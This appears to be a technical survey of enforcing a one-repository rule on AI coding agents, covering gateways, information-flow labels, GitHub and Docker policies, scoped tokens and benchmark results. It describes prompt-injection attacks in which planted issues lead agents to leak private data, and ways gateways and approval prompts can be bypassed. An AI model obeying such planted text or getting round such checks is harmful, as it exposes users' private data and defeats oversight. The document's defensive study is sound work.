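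If the agent calls a tool that reads Alice's email, R(c) is empty. The strict rule refuses the call because a message in her inbox could quote a file from `payroll`. A team that needs the email tool has to make an exception and justify it separately.

Refusing whatever the gateway cannot identify follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends for all protection mechanisms. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks legitimate work, so someone soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and normal use may never reveal it. Docker's gateway forwards a call when the script prints nothing, which is the riskier default.

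The proof shows by induction that the session starts clean and that no single call can change that. "Session" here means everything the agent can draw on, including the conversation and any saved notes.

1. Before the first call, the session contains no data from any repository other than r.
2. Suppose this is still true when the agent proposes a call c.
3. If the gateway refuses c, GitHub never receives it. The agent gets only the gateway's own message, so no data from another repository enters.
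4. If the gateway allows c, then R(c) = {r}. The call reads nothing outside r, so its result brings in nothing from another repository.
5. In both cases the session is still clean when the agent proposes its next call, so it stays clean after any number of calls.
6. The agent therefore has no data from another repository to include in a write, and any write that the gateway allows goes only to r.

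With first-use binding, nobody knows r before the first call, so the session must start with no repository data at all.

The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its calls, so it also covers a model that obeys every planted instruction. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' tool calls, is also designed to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

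A gateway can enforce the rule because every breach happens at a particular call. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies which policies a program can enforce by watching another run. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, the sequence of actions must be enough to show whether the watched program has complied, and a compliant sequence must have complied at every earlier point. Here the first violation is the first call with R(c) ≠ {r}, and the gateway can stop that call before it reaches GitHub.

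The gateway's refusals could still reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that is denied a file, infers from the wording of the denial that the file exists, and can then report this to an outsider. The one-repository rule avoids this leak if the gateway decides only from the names in the call, because it then refuses `payroll` in the same way whether or not that repository exists. If the gateway first queries GitHub about the repository, its refusals may differ depending on whether the repository exists.

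### The four assumptions

The proof relies on four assumptions:

- Every route to a repository passes through the gateway.
- The gateway computes R(c) correctly.
- The session starts without data from elsewhere.
- The agent cannot alter the policy or its stored state.

Much of this list comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. It describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is authorised to do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test. If the gateway meets the first two conditions, the agent can't tamper with the policy or bypass the check. Keeping the gateway small makes errors in R(c) easier to find, but doesn't guarantee that R(c) is correct. Anderson doesn't require a clean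 start, because a reference monitor checks whether each access is authorised, regardless of what information the program already has.

Complete mediation is Saltzer and Schroeder's term for the requirement to check every access. It also covers start-up, recovery and maintenance, so a gateway that forwarded calls unchecked while restarting would violate it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies the principle to AI agents and stresses that the check must happen at every attempt, not just the first. After a user clicks "Always Allow", later attempts go unchecked.

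Checking every tool call may not be enough. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at this layer can check only the actions an agent declares. If the agent asks to run a test script, the gateway may receive the script's name but not the requests the script sends to GitHub. *Kairos* puts its monitor on the host machine, through which all the agent's input and output must pass, and isolates the agent from other channels. A gateway for tool calls needs a similar safeguard, such as a firewall that blocks direct connections to GitHub.

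The gateway has to decide before the server runs the call, so in practice it estimates R(c). The estimate need not be exact. If it always includes every repository in R(c), a call whose estimate is {r} cannot touch any other repository. Extra repositories in the estimate cause needless refusals, and a missing one can let private data in. Comparing the estimate with {r} takes one line of code, but making the estimate reliable is harder, because it requires knowing what every tool on the server does and keeping up when the server changes. *Agenra* gives a related example, in which the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking up addresses but a compromised directory returns the wrong one.

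Agents that keep notes between sessions can easily lose a clean start. If yesterday's session on `payroll` left a salary in the agent's memory, today's session on `webshop` begins with private data. Alice would cause the same problem by pasting the salary into the chat halfway through. In either case, the agent could then publish the salary in `webshop` without making a forbidden call.

*Agenra* protects the policy by letting the agent request actions but not change the rules or issue approvals, and it requires the monitor and the path of tool calls to be protected. An agent that could delete Docker's session file from the command line would violate this assumption.

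### The Chinese Wall policy

The idea that past reading should limit future reading has a precedent in finance. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule for analysts who handle confidential information about their firm's clients. Each company's files form one dataset, and competing companies' datasets belong to the same conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any dataset. After opening Oil Company-A's dataset, the analyst may still open Bank-A's, but the system must refuse access to Oil Company-B's.

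Let x be a file's conflict class and y its company dataset. The system records every file that the analyst opens, and it grants a new file f only if every earlier file e satisfies

x(e) ≠ x(f) or y(e) = y(f)

Each earlier file must therefore belong to a different class or to the same company. If all of Alice's repositories are in one class, the first condition is never true. That leaves y(e) = y(f), so each call must go to the same repository as the calls before it. This is the one-repository rule with first-use binding. Brewer and Nash also start with an empty record and always grant the first request.

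Brewer and Nash also needed a rule for writing. Suppose one analyst can read Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and another can read Oil Company-B and Bank-A. If the first copies oil data into Bank-A's files, the second can learn about both oil companies. They therefore forbid writing to one company's dataset if the writer can read another's, with an exception for sanitised data, which no longer reveals the company it came from. They prove that unsanitised data then stays in its own dataset. A session bound to one repository meets this condition because the agent cannot read a second one.

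In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) objected that the writing rule was unworkable for people because an analyst assigned to two companies could no longer write anything into the system. He blamed Brewer and Nash for treating analysts and the programs they run as the same thing. In his version, an analyst can work for a bank and an oil company, but each running program can read and write only one company's data.

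Sandhu's restriction is very close to the one-repository rule if Alice is the analyst and her agent's session is the program. Sandhu wanted to stop a similar threat, Trojan horses, which are programs that misuse their user's access without the user knowing. He considered it futile to build such controls against dishonest analysts, who could telephone a newspaper instead. The one-repository rule likewise protects Alice from a misled agent but doesn't restrain Alice herself.

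Brewer and Nash's policy lasts longer than the rule because it applies to the person rather than to a session. They warn against treating each process separately, because a user could then open competing datasets through different processes. The rule lets Alice do this by opening `payroll` in a new session. Their policy is also looser in one respect, since an analyst can read one dataset from every class as well as any sanitised information, whereas an agent bound to `webshop` cannot read a second repository even if it is public.

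Brewer and Nash show that a rule this strict requires at least five analysts to cover a class of five companies. By the same reasoning, an agent needs at least five sessions to work through five repositories, and it can't compare any two of them directly.

### Secrecy and integrity labels

Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) re-examined the Brewer–Nash model and pointed out that it can revoke write access. For example, an analyst who may write to Bank-A's files loses that right after reading Oil Company-A's. An agent could work under a similar rule that lets it read from several repositories but limits where it can write.

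Information-flow control does this by labelling data. In the version that GitHub Next describes, each agent and each piece of data has a secrecy label and an integrity label, both of which are sets of tags. Secrecy tags record where data came from, and integrity tags record how far it can be trusted. Let S and I stand for the two labels, a for the agent, and d for whatever it reads or writes. An operation must pass both tests in its row:

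| Operation | Secrecy test | Integrity test |
|---|---|---|
| Read | S(d) ⊆ S(a) | I(d) ⊇ I(a) |
| Write | S(d) ⊇ S(a) | I(d) ⊆ I(a) |

A ⊆ B means that every tag in A is also in B, and A ⊇ B means the reverse. To read private data, the agent needs that data's secrecy tags. It can then write only to places that have all of its secrecy tags.

Suppose `webshop` calculates discounts with a private library, `pricing`. Customers report wrong prices, and Alice asks her agent whether the fault is in the application or the library, so the agent has to read both. The label of `pricing` contains one secrecy tag, `repo:alice/pricing`, and the agent has the same tag. `webshop` is public, so its label is empty. The table omits integrity.

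| Call | One-repository rule, bound to `webshop` | Secrecy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Read `webshop` | Allow | Allow |
| Read `pricing` | Refuse | Allow |
| Write to `pricing` | Refuse | Allow |
| Write to `webshop` | Allow | Refuse, because `webshop` lacks the agent's tag |

Binding the session to `pricing` would not help, because the agent could then not read `webshop`. With labels, it can find the fault and repair the library or report back to Alice. It cannot open a pull request in `webshop`, even to correct one harmless line, because the test depends on the agent's label, not the line's content. *Kairos* argues that any monitor that can only allow or refuse must sometimes block legitimate work or let attacks through. These labels err on the side of blocking legitimate work. Alice could make the correction herself, or describe it to an agent in a new session without the `pricing` tag.

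Under GitHub Next's rules, the agent must have the tag before it reads `pricing`, so it cannot write to `webshop` at any point in the session. Sandhu instead let a user's label grow as the user read more. An agent with a growing label could write to `webshop` until it first read `pricing`. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a comparable monitor for trust. The agent starts with a set of permitted tools, and the monitor can withdraw some of them once the agent has read untrusted content.

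Labels are more flexible than the one-repository rule but harder to get right. They allow private data from other repositories into the session, which the rule prevents, so the system has to control every way that data could leave. Sandhu notes in a tutorial that such access controls do not cover covert channels, which carry information by means not intended for communication.

In GitHub Next's design, a component called a guard interprets GitHub's data and assigns the labels, while a small reference monitor only compares sets of tags. The monitor is simple enough to analyse, as Anderson wanted, but if the guard labels a private file as public, the monitor will let it out. GitHub Next also says that its workflows track secrecy but do not yet use it to prevent leaks.

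### Harm within the bound repository

Even when all four assumptions are true, the one-repository rule prevents only the unauthorised release of information from one repository to another. The proof does not cover release within the bound repository. It also does not cover the two other harms that Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish, unauthorised modification of information and denial of use, where an intruder keeps legitimate users out.

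A public repository can contain information that is not public, such as draft reports of security flaws, which GitHub lets maintainers hide from visitors. If the agent can read such a draft in `webshop`, a planted issue could make it copy the details into a public comment. The gateway allows both the read and the comment because they touch only `webshop`. In a session bound to `payroll`, a call that made the whole repository public would also satisfy the rule, if the server offered a tool for it and Alice's credential allowed the change.

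The agent can also damage the code. A stranger could write an issue that leads it to delete files from `webshop` or add a security flaw, and R(c) would still be {`alice/webshop`}. Anderson's reference monitor would distinguish permission to read from permission to write, but the one-repository rule does not. Running GitHub's server in read-only mode would prevent the damage, but it would also stop the agent from making useful changes through that server.

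Integrity labels offer a middle course. To read issues from strangers, the agent has to accept data with no integrity tags, so its own integrity label must be empty. The write rule then lets it write only to places whose integrity labels are also empty. If the comments under an issue have an empty label and the main branch does not, the agent can reply to strangers but cannot change the code on that branch.

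## Systems in use: what their documentation says they enforce

Two of the proof's four assumptions depend on how a vendor builds its product. Every route to a repository must pass through the gateway, and the agent must not be able to change the policy. GitHub and Docker both document gateways that could enforce a one-repository rule under those conditions. GitHub also issues scoped tokens, which put the limit in the credential and need no gateway.

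Documentation is good evidence of a vendor's intentions and default settings, but weak evidence of what happens under attack. Elad Meged of the security firm Novee set up Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, as Google recommends for automated jobs that handle untrusted input. The software still failed to enforce a restriction the operator had configured, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026).

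### Which repositories an agent may read

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product that Levi attacked in GitLost, has a setting that comes close to the one-repository rule. A team puts it at the top of the workflow's Markdown file. For an agent that sorts issues in `webshop`, the settings could include these lines:

```yaml
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: current
    min-integrity: unapproved
```

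The `allowed-repos` setting controls which repositories the agent can access through GitHub's tools. GitHub defines `current` as the repository where the workflow runs. This is declared binding, because the policy exists before the agent reads anything.

A team can also name one repository (`alice/webshop`), all of an owner's repositories (`alice/*`) or those whose names start with a given prefix (`alice/web*`). The prefix form needs care because it would also cover a private repository called `web-passwords` that Alice creates later. Two more values are `public`, for any public repository, and `all`, for any repository that the workflow's token can open.

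The default is `all`, so if a team leaves the setting out, only the token limits the agent's access. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, the tools can normally read the current repository and all public ones. To let them read other private repositories, a team has to add a personal access token or a GitHub App, a separate identity that an organisation creates for a program. But once someone adds a broad token for one purpose, the agent can read everything the token gives access to. Noma's workflow had a token of this kind.

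GitHub has a commercial reason to keep the default wide. When GitHub (2026) opened Agentic Workflows to a public preview on 11 June, it quoted a customer at Carvana, an online car dealer, who praised changes that span several repositories. Still, `current` would be the better default by Saltzer and Schroeder's principle. Teams would notice at once if the default refused access they needed, and would add a line to the file, but they may never notice access they don't need.

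### Whose text an agent may read

The `min-integrity` setting fixes how much trust the integrity filter requires. GitHub defines four levels that a team can choose:

| Level | Content that qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| `approved` | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
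| `none` | Everything else, including issues from accounts with no link to the project |

Each level also admits the content in the rows above it. By default, GitHub applies `approved` in public repositories and no filter in private ones. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) dates these defaults to version 0.60.0, released on 17 March 2026.

The public default would filter out a stranger's planted issue, but also most of the bug reports an issue-sorting agent is meant to read. For the same reason, GitHub's own sample workflow for maintaining a repository, *Example*, lowers the level to `unapproved` so that the agent can see issues from contributors. A patient attacker could then qualify as a contributor by first getting a small correction merged.

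Maintainers can adjust the filter for single items. They can choose one label that promotes an issue to `approved` and another that demotes it, and a list of blocked users overrides everything else. A team can therefore let a stranger's report through after a person has read it.

The `min-integrity` filter selects text by how far the agent should trust it and doesn't control who sees that text afterwards. GitHub counts everything in a private repository as at least `approved`, so the README of `testlocal` would pass at that level. `allowed-repos` is the setting that keeps the agent away from private files. GitHub requires `min-integrity` in any workflow that sets `allowed-repos`, so a team that wants only the repository limit has to set `min-integrity` to `none`.

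### Containers and the command line

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design in which the agent runs in its own container behind a firewall. The agent reaches its tools through the gateway, which runs in a separate trusted container, so the gateway's state is outside the agent's container. The agent reaches the language model through another proxy.

GitHub assumes that an attacker may compromise any container, including the agent's, and make it do anything its privileges allow. It trusts the hardware, the kernel and the software that runs the containers, and it leaves covert channels out of scope. As documented, the workflows therefore meet the assumption that the agent cannot alter the policy, as long as the agent cannot break out of its container.

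The `gh` program does not use MCP. In `gh-proxy`, the access mode that GitHub recommends, the agent uses a copy of `gh` that is already logged in, and no GitHub MCP server runs. GitHub Next says the repository policy still applies in this mode.

A workflow may also call `gh` before the agent starts, for instance to collect recent issues into a file. If the workflow sets a policy, the compiler adds a proxy that applies `allowed-repos` and `min-integrity` to these early calls. The proxy does not apply the lists of blocked users or labels, which the system works out only later. If a team sets `min-integrity` to `none` and blocks a known spammer, a setup step could still pass that spammer's text to the agent. Teams can also turn the proxy off.

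### What an agent may write

By default the agent has only read permissions. GitHub routes writes through "safe outputs", which the workflow file lists by type, such as `create-issue` or `add-comment`. A separate job with its own narrow permissions validates each output before posting it. If the file lists only `add-comment`, the agent cannot change code this way, even if a planted issue contains instructions to do so. It can still put the wrong text in a comment, as Levi's agent did.

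The gateway also controls writing with secrecy labels. A write-only server, such as the one that collects proposed comments, can have a list of labels it accepts. But GitHub derives this list from the repositories that the agent may read. If the agent may read only `alice/webshop`, the server accepts data labelled as coming from that repository. If the repository setting is `all` or `public`, the server accepts everything.

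The list therefore adds little protection, because the agent may write out anything it may read. GitHub's stated purpose is to keep permitted writes working. A repository setting of `all` would have produced a policy that accepts every comment, which likely explains the one in Noma's run.

GitHub's hosted MCP server also scans the content of tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials, so it may catch an access key being written to a public issue. It would probably have missed the salary in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

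Limiting what an agent can read also does not limit where it can write. A March 2026 release added a target repository to the operation that updates project boards, so that a board could cover items from any repository. A team that wants to bind a workflow to one repository has to check the targets of the workflow's safe outputs as well as `allowed-repos`.

### From private repositories to public ones

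Integrity filtering alone cannot prevent leaks between repositories. When GitHub Next described this filtering, the workflows tracked secrecy but did not enforce it. GitHub Next's article is undated and uses an older name for `allowed-repos`, so it probably describes an earlier version.

GitHub has since changed at least part of this. On 12 July 2026, six days after Levi disclosed GitLost, GitHub's developers merged a pull request (GitHub, *feat*, 2026) that added a setting called `private-to-public-flows`. The setting lets a team turn off protections against private data reaching public places, which implies that those protections are otherwise on. The pull request cites version 1.15.0 of GitHub's gateway specification for these protections. Version 1.14.0 lists no fields for them.

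There appear to be two protections. The first, `forcePublicRepos`, overrides the repository setting when the workflow runs, apparently so that an agent working in a public repository can read only public ones. The second seems to make servers that write check whether their destination is public. The value `allow` turns off both, but the compiler rejects it in strict mode. A team can instead exempt named servers from the destination check and keep the override.

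The release notes in GitHub's *v0.82.12* list a related fix in version 0.82.9, from 13 July. By default, the `gh` proxy now blocks workflows in public repositories from accessing private ones. mcp.directory's finding that GitHub had not changed the code after GitLost was therefore out of date by mid-July. The fix may have been a response to GitLost, but the timing does not prove it.

If the new defaults work as their names suggest, an agent in the public repository `poc` could no longer read the private `testlocal`. The tests in the pull request do not confirm this, because they check only that the compiler reads the new setting and passes the right values to the gateway. They do not run a planted issue against the finished system.

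Even when it works, this kind of protection is narrower than the one-repository rule, because it depends only on whether a repository is public. Suppose a workflow in the private repository `pricing` has a token that also gives access to `payroll`, which is private too. The agent could copy salaries into `pricing`, where more of Alice's colleagues can read them, and the protection would not apply. With `allowed-repos: current`, the gateway would block the agent from reading `payroll`.

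### A one-repository policy for Docker's gateway

An administrator writes Docker's newer policies in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, and the gateway evaluates them on each request. Docker's *MCP policy reference* describes two kinds of statement, `permit` and `forbid`. The gateway denies a call unless a `permit` matches, and a matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`. This default is safer than that of Docker's interceptors, but it applies only to users for whom the organisation has activated enforcement. According to Docker, the gateway permits all MCP activity for everyone else.

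Conditions can refer to a call's arguments. Docker's own example permits an agent to approve expenses up to 500. The same form can express a one-repository rule for Alice:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when {
  resource in MCP::Server::"github" &&
  context has args &&
  context.args has owner &&
  context.args has repo &&
  context.args.owner == "alice" &&
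  context.args.repo == "webshop"
};
```

Here `github` is the name a developer gave GitHub's MCP server when registering it. A call to list the issues in `webshop` matches the statement, so the gateway forwards it. A call for `payroll` doesn't match it, so the gateway denies the call. The gateway also denies a search of Alice's whole account, which lacks the required arguments, and a call to an email server, which has a different name.

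The rule holds only if no other statement permits the same calls. Docker suggests that organisations that prefer to list what they prohibit start with a `permit` that covers everything, which would allow `payroll`. A `forbid` could block it, but its conditions are easy to get wrong when a call lacks an argument.

Developers also choose the names of the servers they register, so someone could name another server `github`. Docker addresses this with a second `permit`, for registration, which accepts that name only with the GitHub server's known address. It does not affect existing registrations.

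Docker's policies cannot reproduce first-use binding, because a condition can use the call's arguments, the time and the properties of the tool, but has no access to earlier calls. The repository therefore has to be written into the policy, which an administrator applies to a team or a whole organisation. Alice cannot work on `webshop` in one session and `payroll` in the next unless someone edits the policy. Docker's policies suit a team whose agents all work on the same repository. The older interceptor is better for a developer who moves between projects, because it keeps a record for each session.

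### Asking for confirmation

An administrator who finds the rule too strict can have the gateway ask before it forwards a call outside `webshop`. The annotation `@requireApproval` turns a `permit` into a request for confirmation:

```cedar
@requireApproval("GitHub call outside alice/webshop")
permit (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when {
  resource in MCP::Server::"github" &&
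  context has args &&
  context.args has owner &&
  context.args has repo &&
  !(context.args.owner == "alice" &&
    context.args.repo == "webshop")
};
```

The last condition excludes `webshop` because a request for approval takes precedence over an ordinary `permit`. Without that condition, Alice would have to confirm every call to her own bound repository, and she would soon stop reading the prompts.

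When the agent requests `payroll`, the gateway sends a question to the client that made the call. If the client returns a confirmation, the gateway evaluates the request again with a digest (a short code computed from the original request) so that nobody can use the confirmation for a different call. Each call needs a new confirmation. If the client cannot show the question, the gateway denies the call.

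The prompt names the server or tool and gives the administrator's reason, but it leaves out the raw arguments. This is a serious weakness for this purpose, because Alice wouldn't see that the repository her agent was trying to open outside `webshop` was `payroll`.

Docker also warns that an autonomous client can answer the approval prompt with a program, without involving a person, and it recommends `forbid` for anything that must never happen. If the client lets the model answer, the planted text that prompted the call can also influence the approval. According to Cloudflare's *WriteGuard*, the company decided against relying on such prompts for its own MCP servers because the prompts behaved differently from one client to another and users could disable them. It built a central policy layer instead.

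### Blocking writes instead

Databricks, a data-platform company, offers a simpler policy for GitHub that blocks writes but does not bind the agent to a repository. According to Databricks' *Tutorial*, when an administrator selects "Disallow writes", the gateway rejects every tool call that would create, change or delete something on GitHub.

This policy would block Invariant Labs' attack at a later step than the one-repository rule would. The agent could still read the private repositories, but the gateway would refuse the pull request that published their contents. The private data would remain in the session, so an agent with an email tool could still send it out. The policy also blocks every legitimate pull request, so Databricks points teams that need some writes to custom policies.

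### Scoped tokens

GitHub issues two kinds of scoped token. The simpler is the fine-grained personal access token, for which Alice chooses the repositories and permissions, such as reading code or issues. For the task in `webshop`, she could create a token that can only read that repository's issues. She could also select "All repositories", so using a fine-grained token does not guarantee that access is limited to one repository.

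An organisation can use a GitHub App to get tokens for a single task. It installs the App on selected repositories, and a program that holds the App's private key requests an installation token from GitHub. The request can limit the token to some of the App's repositories and permissions, and the token expires after a short time. A program that starts Alice's sessions could request a token for `webshop` in the morning and one for `payroll` in the afternoon. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends Apps over personal tokens for work across repositories. The program has to keep the private key away from the agent, since anyone with the key can request tokens for every repository where the App is installed.

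Scoped tokens are useful because GitHub enforces their limits on every route. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) shows the risk of broader tokens. It describes a tool that uses a stolen token to plant a workflow in every repository the token can open. The workflow prints the repository's secrets into a log, which the tool downloads. The security firm Wiz recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts.

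The attackers called GitHub's API directly and did not need an AI agent, so a gateway in front of one would have made no difference. A token limited to one repository would have confined each theft to that repository.

Expiry helps because people are slow to revoke leaked credentials. Revoking them by hand takes about 40 days on average, and roughly one exposed secret in five stays valid for more than 90 days, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026). These figures cover many kinds of secret, not just GitHub tokens, but they suggest that automatic expiry prevents a good deal of misuse.

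Invariant Labs objects that fixed permissions are too rigid, which is fair for personal tokens that people create by hand. If Alice needs a new token whenever she changes projects, she will probably create one that covers everything and keep it. The objection is much weaker against installation tokens, because a program can request a new one for each session. That amounts to declared binding enforced by GitHub.

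A token's permissions, however, don't depend on what the agent has already accessed. If the token lets an agent read `payroll` and write to `webshop`, GitHub will accept both requests in either order.

### Choosing between a token and an interceptor

| Question | Scoped token | Interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the limit? | GitHub | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Which requests does it cover? | All requests made with the token, including a thief's | Only calls that pass through the gateway |
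| When does someone choose the repository? | Before GitHub issues the token | Before the session, or through the first call |
| What happens when a call names no repository? | GitHub leaves out private repositories that the token does not cover | The gateway has to work out which repositories the call touches, or refuse it |
| Can the agent read other public repositories? | Yes, as anyone can | No |
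| Can the limit depend on earlier calls? | No | Yes, if the gateway keeps a record |

If an unattended workflow needs only its own repository, GitHub's default token is usually enough to protect other private repositories. Adding the line `allowed-repos: current` keeps the limit in place if a colleague later adds a broader token.

On a developer's laptop, the scoped token matters more, because an agent can run `gh` without going through the gateway. The token helps only if the agent cannot also use the developer's own login, so the agent should run in a container or on a separate machine without that login. Haulos's *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* lists a sandbox and a short-lived scoped token among the precautions for private code.

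His list also includes passing the token to the agent in an environment variable, which is convenient but leaves the token where the agent can read it. GitHub warns, in its account of its own architecture, that a prompt-injected agent with a command line can search configuration files and running processes for credentials and then publish them. A gateway can hold the token instead, so the agent makes calls without receiving it. This is a good reason to use a gateway even when the token is already narrowly scoped.

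Teams should use both controls when an agent needs more than one repository. To compare `webshop` with the private library `pricing`, Alice's agent needs a token that covers both, and GitHub will then block its access to `payroll` by every route. But the token cannot stop the agent from copying private code from `pricing` into a public issue in `webshop`. An interceptor that records earlier calls can prevent this by refusing any write to `webshop` after the agent has read `pricing`.

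## Controlled experiments: how well call-by-call policies work

Experiments can measure how often a gateway refuses the calls it should and how much legitimate work it also refuses. Three 2026 preprints, none yet peer-reviewed, do this for systems that check each tool call. In each, the researchers tested their own system. The experiments also rely on most of the formal argument's assumptions, especially that every call passes through the gateway.

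### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest alternative to a gateway is a sentence in the prompt that tells the agent what it may not do. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared such instructions with a gateway that hides forbidden tools. The test used 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each with a tag such as "payments" or "developer". An agent's role determines which tags it may use. When the agent asks for the list of tools, the gateway leaves out those its role does not allow. It checks the tag again at each call, in case the model names a tool that was not on its list.

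Uppala wrote 200 requests that push an agent towards a tool outside its role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay an urgent refund. Given this request, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose Stripe's refund tool. The table gives the share of the 200 requests for which each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No restriction | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Gateway |
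|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model cannot pick a tool that the gateway has removed. The figures for the prompt are more informative. Even when the prompt listed every permitted tool and explicitly banned the rest, no model obeyed every time, and the most capable model did not have the lowest failure rate.

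The test probably understates how well prompts work, because it forced the model to choose a tool every time, while agents can normally answer without one. In a second test, Uppala let the models answer without a tool and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. When only the prompt restricted the models, Haiku called no tool for 99% of the requests, Qwen for 35% and Llama for 13%. The two tests used different requests, so their rates are not directly comparable, but much of Haiku's 11.5% in the first test may come from the forced choice.

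On 140 ordinary requests, the gateway raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% compared with the prompt, but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The gateway refused no permitted calls, so these changes must come from how each model handled a different list of tools. Haiku completed fewer than one request in five under every condition, which makes its results here hard to interpret.

Processing a request for the list of tools took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Nobody would notice this delay, because a language model usually needs at least half a second to respond. However, the measurement comes from a single machine and covers only listing the tools, not checking the calls.

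Hiding tools would not protect Alice, whose agent reads `webshop` and `payroll` with the same tool.

### AgentDojo and its two measures

Most of the other experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work in an office suite, Slack, travel booking and banking. It contains 97 user tasks. In one, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event and what their email addresses are. To attack the agent, the benchmark hides an instruction in the event's description to email an address the attacker controls. Pairing user tasks with attacker goals gives 629 attacked cases in an early version of the benchmark and 949 in version 1.2.2.

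Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. They also report utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes, both with and without attacks. Neither number means much alone, because a gateway that refused every call would reduce both to zero.

### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses capabilities, the references with built-in rights that Hardy wanted to use instead of names. The agent states a purpose with each call it proposes, and a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed capability for one action on one resource in one session. This capability resembles a scoped token that lasts for seconds. In the banking policy, a capability to send money covers one transfer, expires after 30 seconds, and is available only if the agent has obtained the capability to read the balance.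 A separate gateway verifies each capability before forwarding the call.

If the policy forbids holding two capabilities together, the engine also stops an agent that has one from getting the other in the same session. Finally, the engine checks where sensitive arguments came from. It lets the agent pay a recipient whom the user named, but not one whose name appeared only in a document the agent read.

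On the 949 attacked cases in AgentDojo, the results were as follows.

| Model | Attack success, alone | Attack success, with AgentCap | Utility under attack, alone | Utility under attack, with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |

AgentCap hardly changed utility under attack, but the models completed fewer tasks with it when there was no attack. GPT-4o completed 79 of the 97 tasks without AgentCap and 76 with it, and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer with it. Utility fell more on InjecAgent, another benchmark, which has 1,054 attacked cases. There AgentCap cut GPT-4o's attack success from 23.2% to 8.6%, but utility under attack also fell by almost 12 percentage points. The checks were fast, each with a median time below 0.2 milliseconds.

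These results are strong, with two reservations. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, so a difference of three tasks could be chance. They also knew what users would ask, because they wrote the policies from the descriptions of the tools and the user tasks. They followed good practice by freezing the policies before the runs and including nothing about particular attacks. But an administrator who writes a policy for Alice does not know what she will want next month, so that policy would probably block more of what she asks for.

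Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o targeted only the text of the agent's reply, which a gateway for tool calls does not control. The others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The gateway applied its policy correctly in these cases, but the policy was incomplete.

Forbidden combinations could keep private code from `pricing` out of `webshop`, much like an interceptor that records earlier calls. But code that the agent has read stays in its conversation after the capability used to read it expires, so the gateway would have to keep counting that read towards a forbidden combination.

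AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each denial and, by default, revokes everything the agent holds after three denials in a row. This contains a hijacked agent quickly, but it also lets a stranger end Alice's session by planting text that provokes three denials in a row.

### The intent-graph audit

Someone has to write AgentCap's policies in advance. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) has a language model write a policy for each task. Before the agent reads anything, GPT-5.2 receives the user's request and the full list of tools. It produces a plan that names the tools the task needs, limits some arguments to values the request determines, and sometimes sets the order of calls. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan. As with declared binding, planted text comes too late to change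 the plan.

Calls that depart from the plan go to a second model, which decides whether the task needs them. This model sees the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the tool results, so text planted in those results can reach it only if the agent has copied it into a call's arguments.

Shavit tested the system on recorded AgentDojo runs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, not with a live agent. The experiment replays the runs and works out which calls the audit would have stopped, on 76 tasks that were not used in development. Replaying runs means assuming that the agent gives up after a refusal. A real agent might find another way to reach the attacker's goal or finish the user's task, so the results overstate security and understate utility.

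The table shows what each part of the plan contributes before the second model reviews anything. "Lookups exempt" means that tools that only read the user's own data skip the audit. An attack counts as successful if the audit misses the first harmful step, and a task counts as interrupted if the audit flags or blocks at least one of its calls.

| What the audit checks | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks interrupted |
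|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | 0% |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Tools, lookups exempt | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Tools and arguments, lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% |
| Tools, arguments and order, lookups exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% |

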